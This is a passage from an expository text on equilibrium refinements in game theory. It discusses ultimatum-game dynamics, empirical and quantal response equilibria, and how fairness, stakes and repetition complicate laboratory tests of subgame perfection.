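- **20% Low offers, 60% rejecters.** Low offers do badly and disappear. As they disappear, rejecters lose less and less, and their share settles at about 53%. Everyone offers a fair split.
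- **50% Low offers, 60% rejecters.** Rejecters lose a lot from the start. Their share drops below 37.5% before Low offers have died out. Low offers then spread and the rejecters disappear.

The fair outcome in the first case is a Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection rejects. A few proposers who keep making Low offers by mistake would slowly reduce the share of responders who reject them, as trembles do in theory. But responders make mistakes too. Suppose a small share of each group leaves in every period and newcomers choose at random. When both shares are very small, the fair outcome survives if turnover is at least about eight times as high among responders as among proposers.

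Gale, Binmore and Samuelson argue that responders are likely to be the noisier group. When Low offers are rare, a responder's plan barely affects her payoff, whereas a proposer who makes a Low offer loses money in every round. They conclude that game theorists should not look only at subgame perfect equilibria when predicting behaviour in the laboratory.

A small standing cost changes this, because it doesn't shrink as Low offers become rare. If planning to reject costs a responder c in every period, perhaps because she has to keep up a reputation for toughness, she loses 2x + c on average. With c = 0.01 and no newcomers, the rejecters eventually disappear, but slowly. If a payoff gap of 1 reduces the odds of meeting a rejecter by a factor of 2.7 in one period, a gap of 0.01 takes 100 periods to do the same. With newcomers, rejection can persist. If almost no proposers make Low offers, it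 stays common enough to deter them as long as turnover among responders is more than about twice c. The cost therefore eliminates rejection only if it is large compared with turnover and the players have enough time.

### Which weakly dominated choices should we expect?

Rodrigo Velez and Alexander Brown have proposed a refinement called empirical equilibrium. It starts from behaviour that an observer could plausibly find in data, in which a player chooses one action more often than another only if it gives her a higher expected payoff. An empirical equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that is the limit of such behaviour.

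In the joint-project game with free joining, Skip never gives a higher payoff than Join. Players who meet the condition therefore never skip more often than they join, so (Skip, Skip) is not an empirical equilibrium.

The condition is less restrictive in the small ultimatum game, where it allows some responders to plan to reject Low offers even though rejection is weakly dominated. As long as a few proposers make Low offers, planning to accept is better than planning to reject, so at most half of the responders can reject. But 37.5% is enough to deter Low offers. Every outcome in which all proposers are fair and between 37.5% and 50% of responders would reject a Low offer is therefore an empirical equilibrium, while an outcome in which all responders would reject is not.

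Quantal response equilibrium can give the same result. If responders choose their plans in advance and λ = 10, there is a logit equilibrium in which almost exactly half of them plan to reject and about one proposer in 20,000 makes a Low offer. If a responder instead decides after seeing a Low offer, rejecting loses her 2 for certain, and she rejects with a probability of about two in a billion. So it matters whether people choose a whole plan or one move at a time, as it did when we asked when the incumbent pays for a price war. Experimenters also have to choose between asking responders for their plans and letting them react to actual offers. Huck and Müller did not ask for plans, partly because other experiments had shown that doing so can change behaviour.

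Fading pressure can't fully explain rejections, however. In the version of Poulsen and Roos's experiment where B always saw A's demand, B could reject it by asking for more than was left. About 22% of B players did so when A demanded 65, 32% when A demanded 70, and 70% when A demanded 80. These players saw the demand and gave up certain money, so many of them must have wanted to turn down an unequal split.

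### Objections to the experiments

People's concern for fairness is the most serious problem in testing a refinement in the laboratory. An experimenter controls how much money people get but not how much they care about each other's money. If a responder would rather have nothing than accept 2 out of 10, rejection isn't dominated in the game she is playing. Her rejection is then evidence that the payoffs in the model were wrong, not that people choose dominated strategies.

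Huck and Müller tried to limit the role of fairness by choosing payoffs so that no outcome was equal and the two main outcomes were about equally unequal. Comparisons between markets also suggest that fairness matters. When firms compete by choosing quantities, the leader gains at the follower's expense. In Hildenbrand's survey, leaders in such markets usually produced less than theory predicts, and followers produced more. When firms with different products compete on price, a leader who charges more helps both firms, and the follower gains more. In an experiment of this kind with 120 students, typical prices in the last five rounds matched the prediction when partners changed every round. The theory seems to do better when the predicted outcome doesn't require anyone to accept being exploited.

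Fairness also restrains people who have a bargaining advantage. In *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen study a game in which the responder can commit in advance to rejecting certain offers. When only the responder can commit, she has the same incentives as a proposer in the ultimatum game. Responders exploited this advantage, but less than theory predicts.

The stakes in Poulsen and Roos's experiment were small, but high enough for many participants to learn something fairly subtle. A B player who wrongly refused to look lost about 12 points, or roughly 45 US cents, and a common complaint is that students have little reason to think hard about such sums. Yet participants learned to refuse information when doing so gained them only 15 points.

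Higher stakes could change the results. Multiplying every payoff by ten, including the cost of a look, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but in a logit model it has the same effect as raising λ from 5 to 50. At a cost of 0.01, the leader then chooses Big about 99% of the time in one equilibrium, but the model also gains an equilibrium in which she almost never does, although the follower still looks 38% of the time. People with more at stake could therefore end up at either outcome, so we can't assume that commitment would succeed in experiments with large sums as it has in experiments with small ones.

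The answer also depends on whether the analyst wants to describe new or experienced players. In Huck and Müller's experiment with 10% noise, first-round choices lean towards Bagwell's prediction and later ones contradict it. Many important decisions, such as entering a market, are closer to a first round than to a tenth. Longer play doesn't always bring people to the predicted equilibrium either. In a 2006 experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, which Hildenbrand also describes, choosing output early was the dominant choice and players had 30 rounds to discover this. The share who chose early rose over time but never went above 72%.

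Repetition can also bore participants. In Huck and Müller's game without noise, leaders chose Small 23 times, and only three of those choices followed a round in which a follower had punished them for choosing Big. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, thought many of the students had understood the game after two rounds and were bored.
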